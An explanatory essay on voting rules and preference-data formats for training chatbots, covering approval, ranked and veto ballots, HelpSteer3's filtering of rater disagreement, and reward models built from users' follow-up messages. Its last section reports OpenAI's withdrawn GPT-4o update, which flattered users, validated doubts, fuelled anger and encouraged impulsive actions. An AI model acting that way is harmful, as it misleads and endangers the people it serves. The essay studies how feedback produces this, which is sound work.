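These gains are large, but they provide little evidence about cycles. The annotator scores each answer separately, and such scores can't form a cycle. DPO also assumes a single reward, so the practical version brings back the restriction that Nash learning was meant to avoid. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that this version doesn't inherit the theory's guarantees. GPT-4o was both teacher and judge in the main runs, and judges tend to favour models trained on their own answers. Each result comes from a single run in 2024, with no human raters.

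### Can a random answer satisfy anyone?

A policy that no rival beats on average can still disappoint most of its users. In the houseplant example, the lottery gives a randomly chosen rater their favourite answer 33% of the time, while always giving A would do so 35% of the time. Whichever answer the lottery picks, about two-thirds of raters would prefer a particular alternative. Pásztor and colleagues add that choosing answers at random is undesirable where users need consistency, since two people who ask the same question may get different advice.

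A defender of the lottery can reply that every fixed answer has the same weakness. Always giving A means that the 33 raters who value precision get their last choice every time. With the lottery, no group always gets its last choice, and each gets its favourite about a third of the time. Liu and colleagues see this as a way to keep minority preferences from disappearing.

Users can also ask the model again. With three groups of equal size and three equally likely answers, a user has a 56% chance of seeing their favourite within two attempts and a 70% chance within three. Pásztor and colleagues improve on this by training a model in two roles. A "leader" writes the first answer, and a "follower" reads it and writes another that most raters would prefer to the first.

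In the houseplant example, the leader would write A, which loses by the smallest margin to its strongest rival. If the user wants something else, the follower offers C, and then B. A is the favourite of 35 raters, C of 32 and B of 33, so everyone sees their favourite within three attempts. All 65 raters whose favourite isn't A prefer C to A, so the second attempt is an improvement for each of them.

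In the experiment with five reward models as voters, the follower's answer beat the leader's 60.5% of the time. The researchers didn't test this with real users rejecting answers as they went along.

Asking again works for questions of style, where the user can recognise the answer they want and the choice doesn't affect anyone else. It works badly when raters disagree about whether the chatbot should help with a dangerous request. If the chatbot refuses only sometimes, a determined user can keep asking until it complies, overriding the raters who wanted a refusal.

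## Would approval or ranked ballots lose less?

Approval and ranked ballots would both lose less than a thumbs-down or a single comparison, though neither settles which answer should win. A ranking records the order in which a rater likes the answers, but not whether any of them is good enough. On an approval ballot, raters mark every answer they consider good enough, without showing which one they like best.

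### What each ballot can express

The number of ways to fill in a ballot is a rough guide to how much a rater can express. The table gives these counts for four answers.

| Ballot | Possible ballots | Order of the answers | Whether any is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pairwise comparison | 2 | For one pair | No |
| One favourite | 4 | First place only | No |
| Any number of approvals | 16 | Approved above unapproved | Yes |
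| Full ranking | 24 | Complete | No |
| Approve, neutral or disapprove for each | 81 | Three levels | Yes |
| Full ranking with a line under the last acceptable answer | 120 | Complete | Yes |

A developer can't work out an approval ballot from a ranking, or the reverse. A rater who ranks A over B over C over D might approve any number of them from the top, from none to all four, so there are five possible approval ballots. A rater who approves only A and B could have any of four rankings.

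Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, count only 15 effective approval ballots for four candidates, because approving everyone has the same effect on an election's result as approving no one. For a developer, however, these two ballots have opposite meanings. Approving all four answers means that any of them would do, while approving none rejects all four, just as a both-bad vote rejects two.

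### The same raters can elect different answers

An earlier section described 100 raters, of whom 51 rank A over B over C and 49 rank B over C over A. The winner depends on what the developer asks them and how the developer counts the replies.

| What raters report | How the developer counts | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only the favourite | Most approvals | 51 | 49 | 0 | A |
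| Approve the top two | Most approvals | 51 | 100 | 49 | B |
| Reject only the worst | Fewest rejections | 49 | 0 | 51 | B |
| Full ranking | Pairwise majorities won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Full ranking | Borda score | 0.51 | 0.745 | 0.245 | B |

Either answer can win under approval voting. If the 49 approve only B, B wins if at least three of the 51 approve it along with A. Full rankings contain more information, but the developer still has to choose between voting rules that produce different winners.

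Some rules also ignore most of what a rich ballot contains. Ceron and Gonzalez, in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, study voting rules without fixing the type of ballot. One condition they consider is that adding a single voter must never replace all the current winners. Borda scoring violates it. Suppose voters give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last, and A leads B by one point. A new voter who ranks B first and A last changes the gap by two points, so B wins outright. Under approval voting, the same voter could only produce a tie. Ceron and Gonzalez prove that a rule must treat every ballot as a list of endorsed candidates, even if voters submitted full rankings, if it meets this condition, treats all voters and candidates alike, and gives consistent results when groups of voters merge.

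### The case for approval voting

Approval voting works best when each voter divides the options into good and bad and has no preference within either group. Suppose 21 people ask a chatbot for a dinner recipe and care only about whether they can eat the result. One person can eat only recipe A, ten can eat only B, and ten can eat A or C. A suits 11 people, and B and C suit ten each, so A wins an approval vote. If everyone names one recipe instead, and two of the last ten name C, B wins with ten votes to nine for A.

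Brams and Fishburn prove that under these conditions approval voting always elects an option that no other option beats by majority. The majorities that a developer can work out from approval ballots always follow the approval totals, as explained in the section on cycles. When raters have no preferences within their good and bad groups, these are their true majorities, so the option with the most approvals wins or ties every pairwise vote. Brams and Fishburn also prove that every other single-round ballot without rankings, including a vote for one favourite and a vote for exactly two, can elect an option that another option beats by majority.

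The theorem assumes that voters approve all the options they like best and none that they like least. With only two levels of preference, that leaves one sensible ballot, so voters gain nothing from strategy. With three levels, more than one ballot is sensible, but all sensible ballots are sincere, meaning that anyone who approves an option also approves everything they like better. No other ballot of this kind ensures sincerity for all three-level preferences.

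When a voter has four or more levels of preference, an insincere approval ballot can be the best one. Suppose a voter ranks A over B over C over D, and every other voter approves either A and B or C and D. A and B will tie, and so will C and D, but the voter doesn't know which pair will be ahead. Approving A and C makes A win if the first pair is ahead and C win if the second pair is. This ballot is insincere because it approves C but not B, which the voter prefers to C.

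Brams and Fishburn give the example of the 1970 US Senate election in New York. The conservative James Buckley won with 39% of the vote, while Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, who were both more liberal, received 37% and 24%. They cite an estimate that Goodell, who came last, would have won an approval vote with about 59%, against about 55% for each of the others, because supporters of both rivals found him acceptable.

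### One set of rankings, many approval results

The 51 to 49 example shows that approval results depend on where voters draw the line. Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, made this the basis of an attack on approval voting. They consider 15 voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
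| 6 | A | C | B |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | A |

C is the Condorcet winner, since it beats A nine to six and B ten to five. If everyone approves their first choice and some also approve their second, A always gets six approvals. B gets between five and nine, depending on how many of the last group approve it, and C gets between four and 15. Any of the three can win, although every voter is sincere and nobody's ranking changes. With twice as many voters in each group, all six orders of finish can occur.

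They prove that this can happen whenever there are three or more options, under any system that lets voters choose among different ways of counting their own ballot. It can happen even when the pairwise majorities form a complete order from best to worst. They conclude that approval voting may be worse than the system it is meant to replace, in which each voter names one candidate.

Brams, Fishburn and Merrill reply in *The responsiveness of approval voting* (1988) that this flexibility is a virtue. Two voters with the same ranking may feel differently about their second choice, and approval voting lets them express that difference. Saari and Van Newenhizen object in *Is approval voting an ‘unmitigated evil’?* (1988) that small fluctuations in voters' decisions can change the result and that small groups can exploit this.

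The 51 to 49 profile gives some support to both sides. As an earlier section showed, comparisons can't show whether B is a good compromise or an answer that neither group values much. If raters approve any answer they value above 0.5, approval ballots pick the better answer in both cases. B wins the first by 100 approvals to 51, and A wins the second by 51 to none. But if raters approve only answers they value above 0.95, A wins the first case by 51 to 49, even though B's average value is nearly twice as high.

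The extra information is therefore useful only if raters draw the line in roughly the same place and keep it there, but their standards can drift. Brams and Fishburn report estimates for the 1968 US presidential election that show how much the line's position can matter. If voters had approved everyone they felt reasonably warm towards, Richard Nixon would have received about 70% and Hubert Humphrey 61%. If they had used their approvals to choose between these two front-runners, the figures would have been 53% and 47%. Nixon wins either way, but both men look much less acceptable in the second case.

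### What a missing approval means

An approval ballot doesn't show why a voter left an option unmarked. As Alcantud and Laruelle (2016), in *Dis&approval voting*, point out, the voter may dislike it, have no feelings about it, or not know enough to judge. They study a ballot with three choices for each option: approve, disapprove, or a neutral choice that covers indifference, abstention and "do not know". The winner is the option with the highest score, where

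score = approvals − disapprovals

Suppose 100 raters read two explanations of a tax rule. Forty approve the first and 60 dislike it. Thirty-five approve the second, and the other 65 don't know enough about tax to judge it. The first explanation wins an approval vote by 40 to 35. On the three-way ballot, the first scores −20 and the second 35.

The three-way ballot separates dislike from indifference and ignorance, but it records the last two as the same answer. A developer might want to treat them differently, by ignoring raters who don't care and replacing those who don't know with better-informed raters.

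Subtracting disapprovals from approvals is a choice to weight them equally. Suppose six raters judge two answers. One rater approves the first answer and five are neutral, while three approve the second and three disapprove. With equal weights, the first answer wins by 1 to 0. If an approval counts double, the second wins by 3 to 2. Alcantud and Laruelle prove that equal weighting follows from two milder conditions and the requirement that options all tie whenever each has as many approvals as disapprovals. Someone who thinks that harm to one person outweighs a benefit to another would reject that requirement.

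The numbers used to label a scale can also affect how people vote. Alcantud and Laruelle cite a field experiment during a French presidential election in which voters gave the lowest mark less often on a scale from −1 to 1 than on one from 0 to 2. The two scales are mathematically equivalent, but a −1 may feel more like a punishment than a 0.

A ballot that collects only rejections has the opposite ambiguity. In the Soviet Union's 1987 local elections, voters crossed out the names of candidates they opposed. If every voter has a definite opinion of every candidate, choosing the candidate with the fewest crosses is equivalent to approval voting. Otherwise, an unknown candidate may do well because nobody has a reason to cross out the name. Thumbs-down data have the same weakness, since an answer with few rejections may be good or may have left most users indifferent.

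### Up and down votes on a list

The weight of a rejection matters more when people choose several things at once. For example, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a language model's constitution, a written list of rules for its behaviour. Participants could approve, disapprove or abstain on each principle. In *Proportionality in Thumbs Up and Down Voting*, Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2025) ask how to choose such a list so that each group has influence in proportion to its size. In their main example, recast here as a vote on principles, 100 voters choose ten of 27 principles.

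| Principles | 60 voters | 40 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 (ten principles) | Neutral | Approve |
| Set 2 (seven principles) | Approve | Disapprove |
| Set 3 (ten principles) | Approve | Neutral |

Choosing the principles with the most approvals would fill the list from sets 2 and 3. The 40 voters would get nothing they approve and might get all seven principles they oppose. A list of six principles from set 3 and four from set 1 seems fairer, because each group gets a share that matches its size and nobody gets a principle they dislike.

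Whether the 40 voters are entitled to those four principles depends on how much a down vote counts. In Kraiczy and colleagues' symmetric model, excluding a principle a voter dislikes counts as much as including one they favour. The 40 voters agree on ten approvals and seven disapprovals, and 40% of 17 is 6.8, so they are guaranteed a satisfaction of at least 6. Leaving out set 2 already gives them 7, so a list drawn entirely from set 3 would meet the guarantee without including any principle they approve.

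The asymmetric model treats representation and protection as separate rights. One rule for this model gives each voter an equal share of a budget of ten units, which voters pool to buy principles they approve. Opposition raises the price:

price = approvals / (approvals − disapprovals)

Principles in sets 1 and 3 have no opponents, so they cost 1 each. Each principle in set 2 has 60 supporters and 40 opponents, so it costs 60/(60 − 40) = 3. The 60 voters have six units and buy six principles from set 3, and the 40 voters buy four from set 1. If set 3 didn't exist, the 60 voters could still buy two principles from set 2, so the minority's opposition would limit these principles without banning them.

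Kraiczy and colleagues think the symmetric model suits selecting comments or blog posts, and the asymmetric one suits representative bodies and public budgets. Under the asymmetric model, voters lose nothing by casting down votes, so they have a reason to oppose principles they don't mind. The researchers therefore recommend limiting how many down votes each person can cast.

### Giving every rater one veto

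Limiting rejections also makes them easier to interpret. A strict rater can give every answer a thumbs-down while a lenient one gives none, so totals partly reflect who voted. Under the veto rule, each voter rejects exactly one option, their least favorite from a list that everyone sees, and the option with the fewest vetoes wins.

Giving each voter one veto and choosing the option with the fewest vetoes protects minorities. With n voters and m options, an option that more than n/m voters veto can't win, because the remaining vetoes average less than n/m across the other m − 1 options, so at least one of those has fewer. With 100 voters and three options, any 34 people can block the option they all like least. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-Approval Veto*, contrast this with voting for one favourite, which guarantees victory to an option that a majority likes best but doesn't protect minorities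 in this way.

Groups can also combine their vetoes. The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced, is the set of options left when every group can block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters. Kondratev and Ianovski (2024), in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, define the number of options that a group of t voters can block as

veto power = (m × t/n, rounded up) − 1

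A group of voters can block an option if every member prefers all the options in some set to it, and the group has enough vetoes to remove everything outside that set. With five voters and six options, as in the paper's example, each group has as many vetoes as it has members.

| Voter | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | C, B, D, E, A, F |
| 2 | C, B, F, A, D, E |
| 3 | C, F, D, E, A, B |
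| 4 | B, F, A, D, E, C |
| 5 | B, F, A, D, E, C |

Each voter can block their last choice, which removes B, C, E and F. Voters 2, 4 and 5 can together block D, because they all prefer A, B and F to D and their three vetoes are enough to remove C, D and E, so only A is left.

A is nobody's first or second choice, and its Borda score is the second lowest of the six. C is the favourite of three of the five voters, and B has the highest Borda score. Kondratev and Ianovski prove that any rule that always chooses from the veto core will sometimes fail to elect a majority's favourite. They think vetoes suit decisions whose outcome everyone must be able to tolerate, such as an international treaty that countries can refuse to join. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) notes that in a presidential election, a winner whom a majority opposes could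 cause conflict.

### Combining first choices with vetoes

In *PluralityVeto* (2022), Kizilkaya and Kempe describe a rule that uses both kinds of information:

1. Each voter names a favourite, and each option's starting score is the number of voters who named it.
2. Options with a score of zero drop out.
3. The voters then take turns. Each subtracts one point from the option they like least among those still standing.
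4. The last option to reach zero wins.

The points always run out on the final turn, because there are as many vetoes as first choices. The next table applies the rule to Saari and Van Newenhizen's 15 voters, with the three groups taking their turns in order.

| Stage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| After the six who rank A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| After the five who rank B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 3 |
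| After the four who rank C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first five voters eliminate B, so the sixth has to take a point from C. The next five take points from A. The first of the last four eliminates A, so C wins. C had the fewest first choices but is the Condorcet winner. C wins here whatever order the voters go in, though in other cases the order can change the result.

Under this rule, an option that more than half the voters like best always wins, so it elects A in the 51 to 49 profile, while the plain veto rule elects B. C has no first choices and drops out at the start, so the 51 voters veto B.

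### Why the rule limits the loss to a factor of three

Kizilkaya and Kempe measure the loss by **metric distortion**. Like the distortion in an earlier section, it is a worst-case ratio, but it compares distances instead of values. Voters and options are points in a space where distance represents disagreement, and each voter ranks closer options higher. The voting rule picks a winner using only the rankings, not the distances. Its metric distortion is the largest possible ratio of the winner's total distance from all voters to that of the best option.

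No deterministic voting rule can guarantee that the winner's total distance from voters is less than three times the best option's. Suppose 100 voters split evenly between two options and the rule picks the first. The 50 who voted for it might be halfway between the two, 1 away from each, while the other 50 are at the second option, 2 away from the winner. The winner's total distance is then 150, three times the loser's 50.

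Kizilkaya and Kempe's rule achieves this limit. To see why, let w be the winner, o the best option, and d the distance between two points.

1. Each veto cancels one first-choice vote. We can therefore pair every voter v with a different voter v′, whose favourite f is the option that v vetoed.
2. The winner was still standing when v vetoed f, so v likes w at least as much as f. Hence d(v, w) ≤ d(v, f).
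3. Going from v to f by way of o and v′ can't be shorter than going directly, so d(v, f) ≤ d(v, o) + d(o, v′) + d(v′, f).
4. Since f is the favourite of v′, d(v′, f) is at most d(v′, o). Therefore d(v, w) ≤ d(v, o) + 2 × d(v′, o).
5. Adding this up over all voters counts each distance to o three times, once for v and twice for v′. The winner's total distance is therefore at most three times that of the best option.

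The rule needs only two replies from each voter, a favourite and a veto. If a rule uses only each voter's favourite and involves no chance, its worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of options. Asking voters for both their best and worst options at the start doesn't remove this growth, according to a bound that Kizilkaya and Kempe cite. The veto is more useful because it comes later and applies only to the options that remain. But voters may have to wait for everyone before them to take a turn. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) presents a version that needs few rounds.

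The factor of 3 isn't comparable with the earlier figures for reward models, which assumed that raters choose with some randomness and that values lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee also depends on the assumption about distances. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) points out that if voters' values can be anything consistent with their rankings, no voting rule can keep the loss below a fixed factor.

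### More protection, higher average cost

The rule does little for minorities because it is designed to minimize total cost. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) study a family of rules in which each voter approves their top k options and then casts k vetoes. When k is 1, the rule is the same as the one above except in how it handles ties. When k equals the number of options, the winner comes from the proportional veto core. The table shows what the rules guarantee when there are ten options. If all members of a group rank the same option last, their vetoes all go to that option until it is eliminated. When k is below ten, only voters outside the group can have approved that option, so the group can block it if its vetoes outnumber those voters.

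| k | Worst-case cost compared with the best option | Group large enough to block its shared last choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | More than half |
| 2 | 5 times | More than a third |
| 5 | 11 times | More than a sixth |
| 10 | 19 times | More than a tenth |

A developer could use k to decide how much average satisfaction to risk to protect a minority. These are worst cases, however, and protecting a minority may typically lower average satisfaction by much less.

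### Which results carry over to chatbot answers?

All these voting rules assume that everyone can read the full list of options, but raters see only a few of the answers a model might write. Approval voting suits this situation best, because a rater can accept or reject one answer without seeing any others. A developer can estimate each answer's approval rate from a separate random sample of raters. If raters divide answers into good and bad, the answer with the highest rate would beat any other in a majority vote, even if nobody has compared the two. But separate samples don't show whether the same people approve of both answers, so the developer still wouldn't know who disagrees with whom.

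Rankings carry over less well, since a rater's favourite among four samples may be much worse than the best answer the model could give. Vetoes carry over even less well, because when a rater sees only two answers, vetoing one is the same as preferring the other, and doesn't show that the rejected answer is worse than those the rater never saw.

The proportional veto core also depends on the number of options, which isn't well defined for a language model. Suppose 30 of 100 raters oppose refusing a request, and a developer lists ten answers, five of which are rewordings of the same refusal. The 30 raters can block only two answers, so at least three refusals remain. If the developer instead lists the refusal once among six different answers, they can block it.

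Another problem with Kizilkaya and Kempe's rule is that it just returns the rater's favourite when only one rater judges each prompt. Even with many raters, its guarantee covers only how the winner compares with the other answers on the list. If every answer is useless, the rule still picks one, whereas approval ballots would show that nobody accepted any.

These methods suit choices among a few fixed policies, such as whether a chatbot should refuse a type of request, comply with a warning, or just comply. Each rater can read all three options, name a favourite, and later cast a veto. Up and down votes also work for longer lists of principles, as long as the developer records which principles each person saw. Otherwise, a principle someone never saw looks the same as one they felt neutral about.

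## What do current preference-data formats keep and discard?

Most preference-data formats record which answer a rater liked better but not what the rater wanted instead, and developers often discard some of what raters report. The table compares seven common formats.

| Format | What the rater wanted instead | Who the rater was | Whether anything was acceptable | What training usually uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
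| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | No | Only with an account or rater code | Yes, for that answer | A good or bad label |
| Forced choice between two answers | Only which of the two | Only with a rater code | No | The winner |
| Choice with tie and both-bad buttons | Only which of the two | Only with a rater code | Yes, if raters use the button consistently | The winner, and sometimes half a win each for a tie |
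| Ranking split into pairs | Only the order of the answers shown | Several verdicts by one person, until the split | No | Separate pairs |
| Numerical ratings | No | Only with a rater code | Only if the scale defines it | The average score |
| Comparison with a written reason | Sometimes | Only with a rater code | Sometimes | The winner, and sometimes by how much |
| The user's next message | Often, if it is a complaint | Several messages by one person | Sometimes | A score that another model infers |

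None of these formats identifies the rater unless the developer also stores a code for each person. The public Chatbot Arena log has such a code but leaves out the prompts and answers. A researcher can see that one voter rejected both answers in two votes, but can't read the answers. PRISM also links each rater's verdicts, which let Ghafouri and colleagues find its inconsistent scores.

A ranking keeps some of this linked information because one person produces all the comparisons in it. Splitting the ranking into anonymous pairs discards the links. In the earlier poem feedback example, full rankings would show whether B or A was the compromise, but after the split every comparison is 50 to 50 in both populations.

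Ratings and comparisons each miss something the other records. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons to HelpSteer2's existing scores. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters' combined verdict still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. But a comparison doesn't show whether the winner would have scored 2 or 5. Reward models trained on the two formats were about equally accurate. The best model for each format scored around 93% or 94% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers.

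### What HelpSteer3 removes before training

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, with 40,476 pairs of answers. The dataset shows how much feedback a developer can collect and then not use. Three to five raters judged each pair, choosing "slightly better", "better" or "much better" for either answer, or "neither response is valid". They explained their choice in a sentence or two.

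The "neither" option resembles Chatbot Arena's both-bad button but has a stricter standard. The guidelines reserve it for egregious failures, where both answers score 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness. If two answers are mediocre but have no critical error, the rater must pick one.

A single "neither" verdict removes the whole pair from the dataset, even if the other raters picked a winner. If each rater independently had a 5% chance of answering "neither", this rule would remove 14% of pairs with three raters and 23% of pairs with five. HelpSteer2-Preference was less drastic, because it discarded the "neither" verdicts but could keep the other verdicts on the same pair.

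The public page for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* dataset lists scores from −3 to 3, with no code for "neither". So outsiders can't count the cases the rule removed or train a reward model to recognise them.

HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3 also give raters no option to mark a tie. Wang and colleagues left it out of HelpSteer2-Preference to discourage neutral ratings and make raters look harder for differences. HelpSteer3's guidelines tell raters who consider two answers tied to slightly prefer the shorter one. If every rater considers the answers tied and follows this rule, the data will show a unanimous slight preference for the shorter answer.

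This rule didn't make the reward models favour short answers overall. In one test, the model trained on the English data picked a correct short answer over an incorrect short one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer. The model therefore still had a strong bias towards length, though the tie rule may have reduced it.

### How filtering removes disagreement

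NVIDIA's researchers combine the raters' verdicts on each pair into one score. They keep the three verdicts closest together, discard the pair if those verdicts span more than two points, and round the average to the nearest whole number. They then leave pairs with a score of zero out of reward model training.

Together, these steps remove every pair on which the remaining raters disagree about the winner. The raters' scale has no zero, so verdicts on opposite sides can be within two points of each other only if they are all −1 or 1. A two-to-one split between these values averages one third or minus one third, which rounds to zero. As a result, a two-to-one majority that rates one answer slightly better has no effect on the reward model.

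Some strong disagreements remain in the training data but look like agreement. Suppose five raters compare two answers and give scores of −3, −2, −2, 2 and 3, where negative scores favor the first answer. Only the three closest scores are averaged, and the result rounds to −2, so the pair counts as a clear win for the first answer. The data omits the scores of the two raters who clearly preferred the second.

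Wang and colleagues used the same steps for HelpSteer2-Preference. They discarded 10% of tasks because the verdicts were too far apart, then 22% of the remaining pairs because their verdicts averaged zero, removing about 30% of the data in total. A measure of agreement among raters, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. They take this as a sign of reliable data, but the rise mainly reflects the removal of verdicts that disagreed.

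The filtering makes sense if raters are there to extend the designers' judgment, the first of Coyne's three roles. A rater who disagrees with the others may have missed an error, which is one of the researchers' two explanations for large disagreements. The other is that the task was "overly subjective". In that case the disagreement may be real, and a reward model trained on the remaining pairs cannot learn about it.

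The guidelines also exclude some conflicts before anyone judges an answer. Raters must skip requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice, so the data omits most disputes over whether a chatbot should help with a risky request. The question about running with a cold might not have been eligible.

The dataset gives little information about the raters. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, but the published breakdown describes them only in groups. About 85% of those who judged general prompts were in the United States, Britain or Canada. The sample records on NVIDIA's page include up to three scores and reasons for each pair but no rater IDs. Without IDs, nobody can check whether the people who preferred short answers on one prompt also did so on another.

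### What written reasons add

Written reasons can show whether an answer was acceptable and what the rater wanted. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a user asks for a program that scrambles text. All three raters preferred the first answer, with scores of −1, −3 and −2. One wrote that it needed improvement but was closer to what the user expected. Another wrote that it followed the instructions accurately and thoroughly. The overall score of −2 doesn't show that these two raters disagreed about whether the answer was good enough.

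In another example, the user asks the chatbot to change one symbol in a program. One answer repeated the whole program with the correction, and the other gave only the corrected line. All three raters preferred the whole program, and one explained that the single line left more work for the user. A developer can tell from this reason that the rater wanted complete, usable code. Knowing this might help with prompts where neither answer provides it.

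The guidelines limit how much raters can reveal about their own tastes. They discourage first-person statements such as "I think that", so a rater who just likes short answers has to describe brevity as a merit of the answer. Two raters with opposite tastes could both write confident statements about quality.

Reward models have so far gained little from these reasons. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to write a comparison of two answers and then name the better one, using the raters' reasons as examples. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench. A version that learned only to name the winner scored 90.0%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 91.5%. Imitating the reasons therefore didn't help the model pick the benchmark's preferred answer, but the experiment didn't test whether the reasons could reveal groups of raters who want different things.

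The Bradley–Terry reward models for HelpSteer3 use only the winner and the strength of the preference. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This keeps some information about intensity, but the labels may not mean the same thing to everyone. One contractor, Scale AI, managed the raters for the English data, and another, Translated, managed those for other languages. Verdicts in the English data were concentrated around "better", while those in the other languages were concentrated around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, although easier prompts could also explain the difference. If training is the reason, the same preference counts for twice as much when it comes from one contractor's raters.

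### What happens to the reward when ties disappear

Leaving out ties and both-bad votes makes raters look more decided than they are. Suppose that, of 100 raters comparing answers y and z, 30 prefer y, 10 prefer z, 40 call a tie and 20 say both are bad. Dropping the last two groups gives y a 75% share, while counting each of their votes as half a win for each answer gives it 60%.

| Treatment of ties and both-bad votes | Share for y | Reward gap | Trained model writes y, with lambda at 0.5 |
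|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 75% | 1.10 | 90% |
| Count half a win each | 60% | 0.41 | 69% |

The values in the last column hold if the base model was equally likely to write either answer. Although only 30 of the 100 raters prefer y, dropping the undecided votes makes the trained model choose y nine times out of ten. Counting each undecided vote as half a win for each answer gives the same result as making undecided raters choose by tossing a fair coin.

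How the developer handles ties can also change which answer has the highest reward. Suppose raters compare A with C and B with C, but never A with B. Ten raters prefer A to C, two prefer C, and 88 see a tie. B beats C by 70 to 30, with no ties. If the developer drops the ties, A's reward is 1.61 above C's and B's is 0.85 above C's, so A comes first. If the developer instead counts each tie as half a win for each answer, A's lead over C shrinks to 0.16 and B comes first.

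NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, a program that prepares the dataset for DPO, handles a score of zero differently, by using the first answer as both "chosen" and "rejected". The reward gap between an answer and itself is always zero, so the loss stays at 0.69 whatever the model does, and the model learns nothing from the pair. Counting the pair as half a win for each answer would have more effect, because it would push the rewards of the two answers towards each other.

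Dropping these votes or splitting them loses the information about quality in a both-bad vote. The rewards would be the same whether all 60 raters without a preference had voted "both are bad" or had loved both answers and called a tie.

Discarding ties and both-bad votes may matter less for ranking models than for training them. Chen and colleagues rated Chatbot Arena's models twice, once counting each tie or both-bad vote as half a win for each model and once using only votes for a winner. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.999. But the correlation would be just as high if every gap between ratings doubled, and in training, the size of the gap between two answers' scores affects how often the model writes each one.

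### Complaints are common in chats, but praise is rare

Chatbot users often say in their next message what was wrong with an answer, without being asked to rate it. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on such messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They first had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative, and only 1% were positive.

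A developer who learned only from explicit comments would see 17 complaints for every compliment. Silence about an answer wouldn't help much, because a satisfied user and one who has given up may both move on to something else. Researchers read a sample of 200 messages and found that 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

They therefore looked for indirect signs of approval. They sorted messages into five levels: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Positive engagement includes relevant follow-up questions, which they interpreted as interest in the answer. They also counted a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one on a similar subject. This added 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive group by 29%, which implies that roughly 55,000 of the final 186,000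 labels were positive.

Most of that approval is inferred. A user may ask a follow-up question because the answer was interesting or because it was confusing. The researchers found that 90% of the reclassified neutral messages they checked supported their interpretation, but they checked only 20.

They dropped the remaining neutral messages and scored the other four levels from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. The reward model estimates the chance that an answer's label is above each level, and its reward is

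r(y) = 1 + P(label above 1) + P(label above 2) + P(label above 3)

Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward, this number can be interpreted on its own. A reward near 1 predicts that the user will reject the answer, and one near 4 predicts that the user will be pleased. The resulting models, trained without any paid comparisons, performed about as well as many conventional reward models on standard tests.

However, the training labels leave out most of what the user wrote. "That's too long" and "you forgot the exceptions" could both become a 1 or a 2, even though the users want opposite changes.

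The researchers also overruled some users' complaints about refusals. A language model judged whether the chatbot had been right to refuse, and the researchers corrected 572 labels as a result, only 0.3% of the total. With these corrections, the smaller of their two reward models correctly preferred a refusal to a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%, but its accuracy on harmless requests fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

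So a few hundred labels largely determined whether the reward model favoured users who wanted help or a policy of refusing. The corrections may well have been right, but they came from a rule about which complaints were justified, and that rule could not have come from counting complaints.

Reward models were also consistently more accurate when the same amount of training data came from the messages of ten times as many users. This suggests that a wide range of users provides more useful feedback than a small group, though the tests measured accuracy on shared benchmarks, not how well the models served people with different tastes.

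### When thumbs agree on the wrong thing

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, described in the first section, shows that combined thumbs data can mislead a developer even when users' wants don't conflict. According to OpenAI, user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Many users may have liked such answers in the moment.

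OpenAI's tests before release had some of the same weakness. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement. It released the update because of the positive signals, a decision it later called wrong.

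OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one answer, often before they could know whether the advice was good, so collecting more of these ratings would not have corrected the problem.

The episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and said each change had looked beneficial on its own. It published no experiment that removed only those ratings. The episode also doesn't show that opposing rejections cancelled out, because the problem came from answers that users tended to like.

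When OpenAI discussed remedies, it acknowledged that users have conflicting tastes. It wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference", and it planned to let users choose among several default personalities.

### How raters' standards changed

Both-bad votes and thumbs-downs contain information about acceptability that comparisons lack, but their meaning can change over time. The best evidence of this is that Chen and colleagues found both-bad votes rose on Chatbot Arena for unchanged pairs of models.

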